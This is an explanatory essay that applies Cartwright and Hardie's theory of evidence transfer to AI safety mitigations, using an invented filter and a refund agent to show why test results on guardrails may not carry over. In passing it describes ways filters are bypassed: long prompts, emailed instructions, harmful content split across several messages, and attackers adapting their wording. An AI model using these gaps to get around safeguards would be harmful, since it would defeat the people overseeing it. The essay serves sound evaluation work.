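# When a safety mitigation that worked in one deployment will work in another

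## What it means for a safety mitigation to have worked

A safety mitigation is anything people add to an AI system, or to its surroundings, to make a harm less likely. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested one such mitigation, a simple filter, at Google DeepMind. It caught about 86% of requests for help with cyberattacks when the prompts were short, but fewer than 1% when the request was inside a very long prompt.

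The filter was the same in both tests, and only the prompts differed. Developers routinely test a mitigation with one model, one set of tools and one group of users, then rely on it somewhere else. The *study setting* ("there") is the model, tools, users and inputs of the original test. The *target setting* ("here") is the deployment in which someone wants to rely on the result. People faced the question of whether success there is a reason for confidence here long before AI. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright discusses it for governments that copy a nutrition or schooling programme from a place where it succeeded. The framework she built with Jeremy Hardie also applies to AI mitigations.

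### Mitigations and the tests people run on them

In refusal training, developers train a model to decline harmful requests, largely by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They also create attacks on the model and train it to handle them, which is called adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers keep finding new failures and developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

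A guardrail is a classifier separate from the model, often a second language model, that screens inputs or outputs and can block them. Kramár and colleagues point out that running a comparably capable second model on every request can double the cost, so they turned to probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes while processing a prompt, so the only extra cost is running the probe itself. Their filter was the simplest kind of probe, which scored each token (a word or piece of a word) and averaged the scores.

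Developers often stack these mitigations, placing an input filter before a refusal-trained model and an output filter after it, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses.

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. Evaluation is broader and covers any systematic assessment of what a model can do or tends to do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of what people manage to do with the model, and warns that both rely on proxies. Since testers can't carry out a biological attack to measure the risk of one, they check whether the model supplies accurate information or shortens the planning.

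Mitigation, red-teaming and evaluation results support different kinds of claim. A mitigation result is a causal claim that fewer harmful outputs got through because the guardrail was in place. A red-teaming result describes the failures that particular testers found with the time and methods they had. If they found none, the system may be safe or the search may have been weak. An evaluation result describes how a model behaved under test, but doesn't establish how it will behave when conditions change.

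### A deployment is more than a model

People always use a model as part of a deployment, so its safety depends on the whole deployment. A deployment is the model together with its harness, its instructions, its users and the inputs that reach it. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

The harness, the software that lets a model act, can matter a great deal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares a model that answers questions in text with an agent, which is the same model inside a harness. The agent takes in long streams of emails, files and web pages rather than a tidy paragraph, and its outputs are actions. It works through many steps and adjusts to the results, and the harness prompts it to plan and lets it keep notes. In one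 experiment the paper cites, a simple harness raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. That experiment measured skill rather than safety, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary. Still, a change that large makes it hard to assume that safety behaviour will stay the same when someone puts a tested model in new software.

Instructions and users matter too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the settings that control how the model picks its words as part of the system under test, and some attacks alter only these. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than having access to a language model. Inputs vary even within one company. Kramár and colleagues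 trained their probes on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another.

The model can change without the customer noticing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance, lists mid-study model updates among the threats to a sound result and recommends using the same version throughout.

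A change in any of these makes a new setting. Many changes make no difference, so the mitigation may still work there. But expecting it to work requires a reason, beyond the old test result, to think that this change is harmless.

### It worked, it works, it will work

Cartwright separates three claims that people confuse: that something works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. Her example is a single sentence by the development economists Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer. They describe the benefits of knowing "which programs work", which is a general claim. They base this claim on credible impact evaluations, each of which shows that a programme worked somewhere. And they expect the evaluations to give "reliable guidance" to governments and donors in other countries, who want to know what will work for them.

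Assuming that what worked in one place will work in another has practical consequences. Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers if they took part in prenatal care and nutritional monitoring and their children attended school regularly. One of its original investigators credited it with inspiring similar programmes in thirty countries. But according to Cartwright, Santiago Levy, the programme's founder, thinks such a programme will obviously fail in many of the places that want one. Some of them lack the clinics that people would have to visit.

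An announcement for an AI guardrail can make the same slide. Take an invented product, Portcullis, and an invented sentence from its launch:

> "Portcullis cut successful attacks by 95% in testing, so it stops jailbreaks and will keep your customer-service agent safe."

A jailbreak is a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards. The vendor's sentence starts with the result of a test, then makes a general claim, "stops jailbreaks", that isn't limited to any model, language or type of attack. It ends with a prediction about a system the vendor has never seen. Suppose the test consisted of single English messages to a chatbot, and the reader runs an agent that works through long email threads and can issue refunds. The test result may be true and the vendor sincere, but the reader still knows very little about whether the mitigation will work on the refund agent.

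The last claim doesn't depend on the middle one, because Portcullis might work for this reader's refund agent and fail in half the other places people install it. To support the last claim, the reader needs a generalisation that covers both the test and the refund agent, plus premises about what the filter does and what else has to be in place.

Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction for comparisons of attack methods. If one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time in a study and another succeeds 40% of the time, saying that the first did better in that study simply describes the results. Calling it the better jailbreak requires an inference about attacks and outputs beyond those observed, and a judgement about what "better" should mean.

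### What the 95% stands for

The attack success rate is the share of red-teaming attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. Say the testers sent 200 harmful prompts. Without Portcullis, the chatbot complied with 80 of them, an attack success rate of 40%. With Portcullis, 190 of the prompts were blocked before they reached the chatbot, which refused 6 of the remaining 10 and complied with 4. The rate therefore fell to 2%, a relative reduction of 95%.

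A guardrail also has its own error rates, including a false negative rate, which is the share of harmful inputs it misses (here 10 in 200, or 5%). This is higher than the attack success rate because the chatbot itself refused some of the inputs the filter missed. If the same filter protected a model that never refuses, all 10 of those attacks would succeed. The filter would still cut successful attacks by 95%, from 200 to 10, so the vendor's statement would remain true even though two and a half times as many attacks would succeed as in the first deployment.

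The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail flags. If Portcullis flagged 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its false positive rate is 2%, which sounds small. But attacks are rare in most real traffic. Suppose that a company receives 100,000 prompts a day and that 100 of them are harmful. With both error rates exactly as in the test:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
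|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 |
| Let through | 5 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only about one flag in 22 is a real attack. The filter performs as it did in the test, but the people who have to review the flags or apologise to blocked customers may reasonably decide to switch it off.

A classifier typically produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary users. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A hospital and a coding service might well choose different thresholds, and would then get different error rates from the same classifier.

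A judge also has to decide what counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for set phrases, or another language model, and Chouldechova and colleagues call it an often highly imperfect stand-in for the standard that people care about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, goes further and argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on how testers try to draw out the harm, how they score it, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample.

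### Right about the test, and right elsewhere

A result has internal validity if it is right about the test that produced it. If the vendor moved to a newer version of the chatbot between the run without Portcullis and the run with it, the new version could account for some of the fall from 40% to 2%. If the judge counted replies that apologised and then gave the instructions as refusals, the measured success rate would be too low. Chance can also mislead, though statisticians usually treat it separately from internal validity. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

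*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of faults of this kind from the step-by-step records of agents under test. Agents on cybersecurity challenges had found the answers in online blogs, which inflated their scores. Other faults made models look less capable than they were. A scoring bug on one benchmark led to a 16% underestimate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some testers had scored refusals as failures, so a model that declined a dangerous task looked unable to do it.

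External validity is whether a result holds elsewhere, with other people, settings, treatments or outcomes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies on this as a separate dimension. Its criteria include whether a study covered several model families, used test conditions close to realistic deployment, and checked for effects of a model's awareness of being tested. Taking more care within a test does not establish external validity. The 86% that Kramár and colleagues measured on short prompts could be exactly right without indicating what happened on long ones. Evidence that a result holds elsewhere is also scarcer than evidence that it holds within the test. Bengio and colleagues call the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses a key challenge for policymakers.

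Whether a flaw is one of internal or external validity depends on what the tester claimed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs out of its allotted computation partway through a cyberattack task. If the benchmark was supposed to measure the agent's general ability to carry out attacks, the limit spoiled the measurement, which is an internal fault. If it was supposed to measure the agent under that limit, the measurement was fine, and the problem arises only when someone applies the result to an attacker with more computation. Similarly, a vendor who tests Portcullis with short English messages and claims to have measured "protection against jailbreaks" has run a poor test. The same test may be a good one if the vendor claims only to have measured protection against short English messages sent to a particular chatbot, but the customer with the refund agent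 still has to work out whether the result applies to that agent.

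## The argument from "it worked there" to "it will work here"

The customer with the refund agent knows that Portcullis cut successful attacks on a chatbot, and wants to conclude that it will cut them on the agent too. Cartwright, in *Evidence*, a collection of her papers, reprints the chapter in which she and Hardie work out what would justify that step. They set it out as an argument with three premises. For an AI mitigation, it reads:

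1. The mitigation played a positive causal role there.
2. It can play the same causal role here.
3. The support factors it needs are present here, in at least some cases.

Therefore, the mitigation will work here.

A mitigation's causal role is the part it plays in bringing about the safe outcome, stated as what it acts on and how. Its support factors are whatever else must be in place for it to have that effect. "Work" is deliberately weak and means only that, in at least some cases, the outcome is better than it would have been without the mitigation. A mitigation can therefore work while making other cases worse, or even while doing more harm than good overall. Cartwright and Hardie settle for this modest conclusion because a stronger one, such as "Portcullis will halve our successful attacks", needs the same premises and several more.

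### What happens when a premise is missing

A well-run experiment supports only the first premise. If researchers assign a measure at random, and the groups with and without it don't differ in any other way that matters, better outcomes in the group with it mean that the measure helped somebody. Its support factors must have been present for the people it helped, but the experiment doesn't identify those factors or provide any information about anywhere else.

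Without the first premise, the measure may have no causal role to carry over. People who own ashtrays get lung cancer more often, but buying an ashtray doesn't cause cancer in any country, so knowing that ashtrays play the same role everywhere gives no reason to expect an effect. Without the second premise, the measure may have worked by a route that doesn't exist in the new place. Without the third, the route may exist but lack something essential, as when a driver presses the accelerator of a car with no fuel.

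Extra evidence for one premise doesn't make up for a gap in another. Cartwright and Hardie illustrate this with a detective novel by Freeman Wills Crofts, in which Inspector French builds a careful case that a man named Carey committed a murder. He has established a motive, an opportunity and a method, and has checked the distances and travel times himself. Part of the case for the motive is that Carey apparently killed himself when a fraud was about to come to light. Then French learns that someone murdered Carey. The case for the motive fails, and the measurements, though still accurate, are no longer evidence of Carey's guilt. In the same way, ten more tests of Portcullis on chatbots would make the first premise very secure, but the customer would know no more about the refund agent.

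If a premise is missing, the conclusion is unsupported but may still be true. Cartwright and Hardie also make the stronger claim that a measure that worked there will not work here if the second or third premise is false. This follows from their formal definition of a shared role, which requires only that the measure be among the causes of the outcome in both places and affect it in the same direction.

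In practice people need a fuller description of the role, because the support factors depend on it. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, give the example of cameras that reduce theft from car parks. If the cameras work by deterring thieves, the owner should make them visible. If they work by letting police catch thieves in the act, the owner should hide them, and there must be enough police close by. With the role described this fully, the cameras could still work even if a premise is false, since cameras that deterred thieves in one car park might catch them in another. But the success in the first car park would no longer be the reason to expect success in the second.

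### Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu covered the rural areas of the worst-nourished districts, where about nine million people lived. It provided feeding and health measures and taught pregnant mothers how to nourish their children. Malnutrition fell significantly, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas.

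Bangladesh then adopted a project modelled on it. After six years, according to an assessment by Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in those without it. Yet caregivers in the project areas generally knew more about how to care for children.

The designers had considered support factors. They knew that education is useless to a mother with no food, so they supplied food as well. Cartwright traces the failure to how families used the food and who controlled it. Many families gave a child the project's food in place of the child's usual share, which then went to someone else in the household. Howard White, whose analysis Cartwright draws on, pointed out that men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh. Where a mother lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the household.

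Cartwright uses these facts to revise, twice, the causal principle that India and Bangladesh might have shared. Paraphrased, her three versions are:

1. If mothers know more about nutrition and the project supplies food for extra meals, their children will be better nourished.
2. If mothers know more about nutrition and children receive extra food, the children will be better nourished.
3. If someone knows more about nutrition, gives the child extra food, controls what the household buys and how it shares out the food, and exercises that control for the child's benefit, the child will be better nourished.

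The first was true in the successful Indian villages but false in Bangladesh. The second accounts for the substituted food, and the third also accounts for who does the shopping and serving.

Each revision describes the cause more abstractly. "Extra food for the child", for example, is more abstract than "food from the project". Handing over the project's food gave the child extra food in Tamil Nadu but often didn't in Bangladesh, although the food itself may have been the same. Cartwright draws a parallel with geometry. A body that moves only by its own inertia follows the shortest path available, which is a great circle (such as the equator) on a sphere and a straight line on a flat plane. Only the more abstract description, "it follows the shortest path", is true on both surfaces.

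In White's account, only a sizeable minority of mothers in Bangladesh lived with their mothers-in-law. Teaching the mothers-in-law would therefore have done nothing for most families, where men would still have done the shopping. This doesn't quite support the simpler explanation that Hardie and Cartwright sometimes give, in which the mother runs the family in Tamil Nadu but the mother-in-law runs it in Bangladesh, so the project educated the wrong woman. The third principle fits White's account better than the slogan "educate the person in charge". But it is a diagnosis made after the failure, and Cartwright doesn't describe a redesigned project that tested it.

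### Small classes and burning houses

In Tennessee, smaller classes raised children's reading scores. California copied the policy, but it failed. Hardie and Cartwright attribute the failure to California introducing small classes quickly and on a large scale. Schools needed many more teachers and had to recruit people with less experience or training. They also needed more classrooms, and took space from activities that had been helping children to read.

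Small classes could have played a causal role in California, but the support factors were missing. Cartwright and Hardie contrast this with eating tomatoes twice a day, which plays no role in teaching children to read, however many good teachers there are. The difference affects what to do next. California could in principle have cut class sizes more slowly and trained more teachers, but more training for the Bangladeshi mothers would not have helped if somebody else decided what the children ate.

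California's policy also created its own teacher shortage, because it cut class sizes everywhere at once. A small trial would never run into that problem. A guardrail that sends its flags to human reviewers could fail in the same way if a team that coped with a pilot had to deal with thousands of false alarms a day.

Philosophers have a precise way of stating how a cause depends on other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains it with an example from J. L. Mackie, a house that burns down after a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't enough by itself, because the fire also needed oxygen and the absence of a sprinkler system. Nor was it necessary, since an arsonist with petrol could have burned the house down too. Simplified, the conditions for the fire are:

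*Fire if and only if (short circuit and oxygen and no sprinklers) or (arsonist and petrol and oxygen) or ...*

Each bracket is a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the fire, though no single set is necessary. The short circuit is a necessary part of its set, because oxygen and missing sprinklers alone don't start a fire. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Cartwright and Hardie think most policies are INUS conditions, and support factors are the other conditions in the policy's set.

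When people explain a fire, they rarely mention the oxygen, because it's always there. Mackie called the background that people hold fixed the causal field. A support factor that is present throughout a study is just as easy to overlook. In Tamil Nadu, mothers controlled their children's food, and nobody had to think about that until the project moved to a place where they didn't.

The other brackets matter too, because several teams of factors can contribute to the same outcome. If another team already produces nearly all of the outcome, adding a measure may make no noticeable difference, even with every support factor in place. Cartwright and Hardie give the example of serving a prisoner a meal low in salt and fat on the night before her execution.

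Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of Cartwright and Hardie's book, points out that knowing a policy's support factors may not settle whether it is worth trying. Suppose California had found enough teachers to staff its small classes, but still had fewer per pupil than Tennessee. Better teaching might or might not have made up for the lower numbers. Checking for support factors is therefore more useful for ruling out a transfer when something essential is missing than for justifying one when everything seems to be present.

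### Chains that break and principles that change

A measure usually produces its effect through several steps, and every step has to hold in the new setting. In Bangladesh the lessons increased people's knowledge, but this didn't lead to better-fed children. An evaluator who measured only what people learned would have reported a success.

Cartwright discusses a subtler way for a chain to go wrong, using a worry among British social workers about pressing fathers to attend parenting classes. The classes can make a father better informed and so help the child. But in a community with different views about a father's role, being made to attend may also humiliate him publicly, and he may then become aggressive, perhaps towards the child. Attending a class is therefore part of two chains with opposite effects, and which one matters more depends on the community. She offers this as a possibility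 and doesn't measure how often it happens.

A principle that holds in one place may hold only there, because it depends on an underlying arrangement of people, habits and technology. Cartwright illustrates this with three toasters on sale in Oxford, at prices from about £41 to £158. They all make toast, but she assumes they have different mechanisms inside. People can't take a shared mechanism for granted even in toasters, which manufacturers design for a single job, so they need evidence before assuming that two different societies share one.

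Such principles can also break when somebody acts on them. The Phillips curve, an observed relationship between inflation and unemployment, seemed to offer governments a way to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationship would break down once politicians tried to use it, because their intervention would change the behaviour that had produced it. Cartwright and Hardie imagine a version of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, for the nutrition project. Mothers who meet at the classes might hear about jobs, go out to work and leave the eldest child to serve the food. Teaching mothers would then no longer improve the children's nutrition, because the project had changed who fed them.

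For this reason, Cartwright and Hardie say that the second and third premises must be true *after* people introduce the measure. This is especially relevant to AI mitigations, because attackers respond to them. A filter may catch nearly all the jailbreaks in circulation when it is tested, but its release gives people a reason to write different ones.

### How evidence can travel a long way

Evidence from one setting can still apply to another. In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) requires only that the causal role hold widely enough to cover both settings, which can otherwise look completely different.

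Physics has the clearest cases. Galileo studied gravity with balls rolling down slopes, and a century later Leonhard Euler could use the same gravitational constant to calculate the path of a cannonball, even though air resistance also affects that path. Gravity contributes to the motion in both cases, whatever other forces are acting.

Cartwright also discusses a similar attempt in economics, to measure how much more people work when their pay rises temporarily. One study looked at vendors in baseball stadiums, who can expect to earn more when the crowd is large, and another at bicycle messengers in Zurich who received a higher commission for a month. If people's response to temporary pay rises is a stable feature of working life, these two unusual jobs could provide evidence about workers in general. Cartwright isn't sure that it is. Even if a study measures a stable quantity, it can't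 establish by itself that the quantity is stable. That takes a well-supported theory, and applying the result in a new setting then takes local knowledge of, say, what counts as a pay rise there.

Surface similarity is a poor guide to whether a result will carry over. Researchers on Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave high-rise public housing, advised extending its results only to people with similar families, surroundings and reasons for moving. Cartwright and Hardie object that the researchers don't explain why those features matter, or why the cities' location doesn't. A better list of features would start from how moving helped the families and what else had to be in place for it to help.

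The same reasoning applies to software. If a filter works on one bank's chatbot, where it checks every input, that might be good evidence that it will work on a coding assistant where it also checks every input. But it might be poor evidence that the filter will work on a second bank's chatbot, where customers can upload documents that bypass it.

### The premises for an input filter

Suppose the vendor describes the role of Portcullis as "blocks harmful messages that users type". This was accurate in the test, where users typed every attack, but it's too concrete for the refund agent, which also receives emails from strangers. A more abstract description is "recognises harmful instructions and stops them before the model acts on them". Screening the user's messages was a way of doing this on the chatbot, but it may not be on the agent, just as handing over the project's food wasn't always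 a way of giving a child more to eat.

If we describe the role this way, the first premise is that Portcullis reduced successful attacks on the chatbot by recognising harmful instructions and stopping them. The vendor's test, if sound, supports this premise.

The second premise is that Portcullis can do the same for the refund agent. This is plausible when an attacker writes an instruction to send money where it shouldn't go, but false when an honest customer asks for a refund and the agent pays the wrong person, because then there is no harmful instruction to recognise.

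The third premise is that the filter's support factors are present. They include at least these:

- Everything that can carry an instruction to the model passes through the filter, including emails, attachments and the results that tools return.
- The harmful part is in the text that the filter processes, and somebody hasn't split it into harmless-looking pieces across several messages.
- Harmful inputs are enough like the ones used to build the filter, in language and style, to score above its threshold.
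- When the filter flags something, the harness stops the agent before the refund goes out.
- False alarms are rare enough that the operator leaves the filter switched on.

Single short English messages to a chatbot would probably meet the first three conditions without anyone arranging it, so the vendor may never have noticed them. Short prompts were such a condition for the probe that Kramár and colleagues tested.

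The agent's tendency to refuse harmful requests isn't on the list, because the filter can block an attack without it. Refusal belongs to a separate set of causes that can produce the same result. It still affects how much difference the filter makes. If the agent already refused every attack, Portcullis would prevent nothing.

The customer needs different kinds of evidence for different items. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether emails pass through the filter and whether a flag really stops a payment. It is much harder to find out whether the filter recognises the attacks that this agent will face, and the answer may change once attackers learn from blocked attempts which wording to avoid.

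### Does the description decide the answer?

Weinberger objects that whether the same-role premise is true can depend on how somebody chooses to write down the causes. Cartwright and Hardie give Bangladesh a causal principle that includes the education of mothers-in-law and leaves out the education of mothers. On that version mothers' education has no role there, and the second premise is false. But a single principle could cover both places:

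*Infant health = (support for mothers' education × mothers' education) + (support for mothers-in-law's education × mothers-in-law's education) + other causes*

The principle for Bangladesh now includes mothers' education too. The second premise is therefore true, and the project failed because the support factors for mothers' education were close to zero. Only the notation has changed; the facts about Bangladesh are the same. Weinberger adds that the distinction between a cause and its support factors is a practical one. People call the short circuit the cause of a fire and the oxygen a condition because of what interests them, though both are equally necessary.

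This is right, but both versions make the same prediction, that teaching mothers will fail in Bangladesh. Likewise, a customer who finds that emails bypass Portcullis could call that a different role or a missing support factor, and would learn the same thing about emailed attacks. To distinguish the two premises, Weinberger suggests that the support-factor premise compares two settings under one description of the causes, while the same-role premise concerns whether that description is the best one available. In practice, a failure of the support-factor premise suggests supplying what's missing, and a failure of the same-role premise suggests changing the measure.

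Weinberger's other complaint is harder to answer. Cartwright and Hardie generalize from "educate the mother" to "educate the person with power over the food". But if mothers in Tamil Nadu also supervise the children, the advice could also be generalized to "educate the person who supervises the child". That version is just as abstract and fits the Indian results equally well, yet it could lead a project in Bangladesh to teach somebody else. The results from Tamil Nadu aren't enough to determine which version is right, and Weinberger finds little guidance on the choice in the book.

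Part of the answer is to study how the measure worked in the original setting. Weinberger discusses the book's example of a nurse who could spot a certain disease in infants unusually early. On reflection, she thought she was noticing changes in their colour, activity and appetite. Researchers can test such an explanation with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. If the nurse relied mostly on colour, other people who can see the colour change should be able to learn the skill. The method requires more complicated experiments than an ordinary trial. Randomising the intermediate step is not enough, because that cuts its connection to the original cause. This is easier for people who test filters than for people who test nutrition projects, since they can repeat the same attack and change only its language or length.

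### Are the premises too hard to establish?

Cartwright and Hardie admit that knowledge of causal roles is hard to get. In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) makes a related criticism of methods that compare mechanisms between two settings. In biology and the social sciences, mechanisms are often so complicated that researchers struggle to understand them even in the laboratory, and they may accept that one thing causes another long before they know how. The reasoning also risks being circular, a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle, because someone who knew enough about the target to confirm the premises might not need the study.

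Some transfers need very little support. Reiss gives the example of parachutes, which prevent serious injury so effectively that differences in people's bones hardly matter. Few AI mitigations have effects that large and that uniform. For the rest, success in one deployment is a reason to expect success in another only if the premises are true, even when the person making the prediction ignores them. *External Validity* (2022) argues that philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when such predictions are good, and that some of them are deductive, so that true premises would guarantee the conclusion. But we can know which premises would be enough and still be far from knowing whether they're true.

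Checking the premises often takes less work than the objection suggests. White learned about the role of mothers-in-law from anthropological literature that the project's designers could have read. California's officials could have counted teachers. When some premises remain uncertain, Cartwright and Hardie recommend being less confident and deciding whether the measure is still worth trying.

### Reiss's case against external validity

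Reiss mainly criticizes the habit of treating the whole problem as one of external validity, where researchers first establish a causal claim in a system they can experiment on and then ask whether it extends to the system they care about. He thinks this gets the order wrong, because researchers choose the first system for the rigorous experiment it allows and end up with a reliable answer to a different question from the one they had.

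He supports this with a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a claim about the target is true after the best available direct study of the target. Let *q* be the probability that the corresponding claim is true of the experimental system after a study there, and *r* the probability that the claim carries over to the target. Extrapolating is better than studying the target directly only if *q* × *r* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.85, *q* has to be above about 0.82. For Portcullis, suppose the vendor's test justifies 95% confidence about the chatbot, and a modest direct test would justify 70% confidence about the refund agent. The customer would have to be more than about 74% sure that the chatbot result carries over for extrapolating to be better than the direct test.

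The calculation is somewhat unfair to extrapolation. A claim can be true of the target even if it was false in the experiment, so *q* × *r* is a minimum. A customer can also use both kinds of evidence, by reading the vendor's results and testing the agent. Still, uncertainty builds up with each step, and a high *q* can distract people from an *r* that nobody has estimated.

Reiss says researchers should start with a hypothesis about the target, ask what they would expect to observe if it were true, and then ask what else could explain those observations. Results from elsewhere can still help by making the hypothesis more specific. In laboratory experiments, for example, mice and rats exposed to the chemical vinyl chloride developed angiosarcoma, an extremely rare liver cancer. Researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. These human data justified the hypothesis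 about humans, because the cancer is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the connection.

Cartwright and Hardie dislike the notion of external validity too. They complain that advice to look for a "sufficiently similar" population is vague and invites people to stop thinking about causes. But they still start from "it worked there", largely because that is the evidence policymakers usually have. By contrast, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* that neglecting external validity, along with construct validity (whether a study's treatments and measurements correspond to the concepts researchers use to describe them), undermines attempts to deduce causes from data. The Bangladeshi project shows why construct validity matters, because "supplemental feeding" was the wrong name for what many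 families did with the food.

For the refund agent, Reiss's advice means writing down the hypothesis first, perhaps that Portcullis will stop strangers from getting refunds by email. The customer would then look for evidence about emails, such as logs of blocked attempts and the results of trying the attack on a copy of the agent. If fraudulent refunds fell after installation, they would also check whether the company had tightened its refund rules in the same month. The vendor's 95% would be worth considering, but the customer would probably learn more from a few days of attacking the agent itself than from another benchmark run on chatbots.

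## Why an average success rate does not carry over

If all three premises are true, Portcullis will stop at least some attacks on the refund agent, but the customer would also like to know how many. The vendor's launch page has a figure, but it is an average over the requests in the vendor's test and could be very different for another set of requests. Cartwright explains why with a short equation for how a measure affects an outcome.

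### What an ideal trial measures

*Y = a + bX + W*

The equation describes one case at a time, and every term can vary between cases. For Portcullis, a case is a single harmful request:

- *Y* is the outcome, which is 1 if no harmful answer gets out and 0 if one does.
- *X* is the measure, which is 1 with Portcullis switched on and 0 with it off.
- *b* is how much difference the measure makes in this case.
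- *W* is the net contribution of other causes that add to the outcome separately, such as the chatbot's own refusals.
- *a* is the baseline that the other terms add to.

An attack can only fail once, so *b* is 0 for any request that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

Now suppose that testers run an ideal trial. They assign requests at random to a group with the measure (*X = x*) or a group without it (*X = x′*). The average outcomes are:

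*With the measure: average a + (average b × x) + average W*

*Without it: average a + (average b × x′) + average W*

Random assignment makes *X* unrelated to *a*, *b* and *W*. Apart from chance, then, the average of *a* is the same in both groups, and so are the averages of *b* and *W*. When the testers subtract one group's average outcome from the other's, *a* and *W* cancel:

*Average effect = average b × (x − x′)*

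Switching a filter on changes *X* from 0 to 1, so the trial measures the average of *b*. In the vendor's test, 120 of the 200 requests ended safely without Portcullis and 196 ended safely with it. The average outcome rose from 0.60 to 0.98, so the average of *b* is 0.38. The vendor's 95% is the same result expressed as the fall in successful attacks, from 80 to 4. A positive average means *b* is positive for at least some requests, as the first premise requires.

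### An average over support factors

Cartwright argues that *b* stands for the support factors, the rest of the set to which an INUS condition belongs, so a measure has no fixed strength. Each combination of support factors gives its own value of *b*, and the trial's average depends on how often each combination came up. The average will be the same somewhere else if each combination is as common there as it was in the trial. Otherwise, Cartwright says, a match would be "an accident of the numbers".

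She quotes a joke from the economist Edward Leamer about a lawyer. When he was young, he lost many cases he should have won, and when he was older, he won many he should have lost, so on average justice was done.

In an invented example, a different guardrail blocks 95% of harmful requests in short English chats, 60% in long documents and 70% in another language. The study tested it mostly on short English chats, but the target deployment has many more long documents and requests in the other language.

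| Kind of harmful request | Share blocked | Share of the study | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English chats | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| Long documents | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| Another language | 70% | 5% | 30% |
| **All requests** | | **92% blocked** | **73.5% blocked** |

The guardrail's average success rate in the study is (0.90 × 95%) + (0.05 × 60%) + (0.05 × 70%) = 92%. In the target, it is (0.30 × 95%) + (0.40 × 60%) + (0.30 × 70%) = 73.5%. The guardrail misses 8% of harmful requests in the study and 26.5% in the target, more than three times the rate, even though its success rate on each kind of request is the same in both.

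The averages can also match by coincidence. A third deployment with 88% short English chats, 12% in the other language and no long documents would also have a 92% block rate. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that the guardrail works equally well everywhere.

Cartwright thinks people should aim for a *good* mix of arrangements rather than the same mix as the study. The US Department of Education has advised schools to look for successful trials in settings similar to their own, but a trial's average includes arrangements in which the measure did very little, or even did harm, and there is no reason to reproduce those. To improve the mix, an operator might translate requests into English before screening them, or divide long documents into short passages, if the guardrail then performs as well as it does on ordinary short chats.

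Attackers can also change the mix. If they notice that long documents get through more often, they will send more of them, and the block rate will fall towards 60%. The operator should therefore look at the block rate for the worst group as well as the average.

### Calculating the effect in the target

The calculation for the target is an example of transport, which means working out an effect in the target setting from results in the study setting plus facts about the target. In words, the formula is:

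*Effect in the target = the sum, over all groups, of (effect in that group in the study × that group's share of the target)*

A guardrail blocks nothing when it is off, so its block rate in each group is also its effect on blocking. Its effect on successful attacks would also depend on the model's own refusals.

In a 2014 paper also called *External Validity*, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduce the formula with a trial in Los Angeles. Researchers there have measured the effect of a treatment in each age group, and want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older on average. The formula becomes:

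*P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)*

*P* is a probability in Los Angeles and *P′* a probability in New York, *y* is the outcome, and the sum is over the age groups *z*. *do(x)* means that somebody sets the treatment to *x* instead of observing people who chose it themselves. The effects come from the experiment in Los Angeles and the ages from ordinary statistics about New York, so nobody has to run an experiment in New York.

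Demographers have made adjustments like this for about a century. The harder part is working out when they're justified. Two conditions matter most:

1. The groups take account of every factor that changes the effect and differs between the settings.
2. The study included every group that is present in the target.

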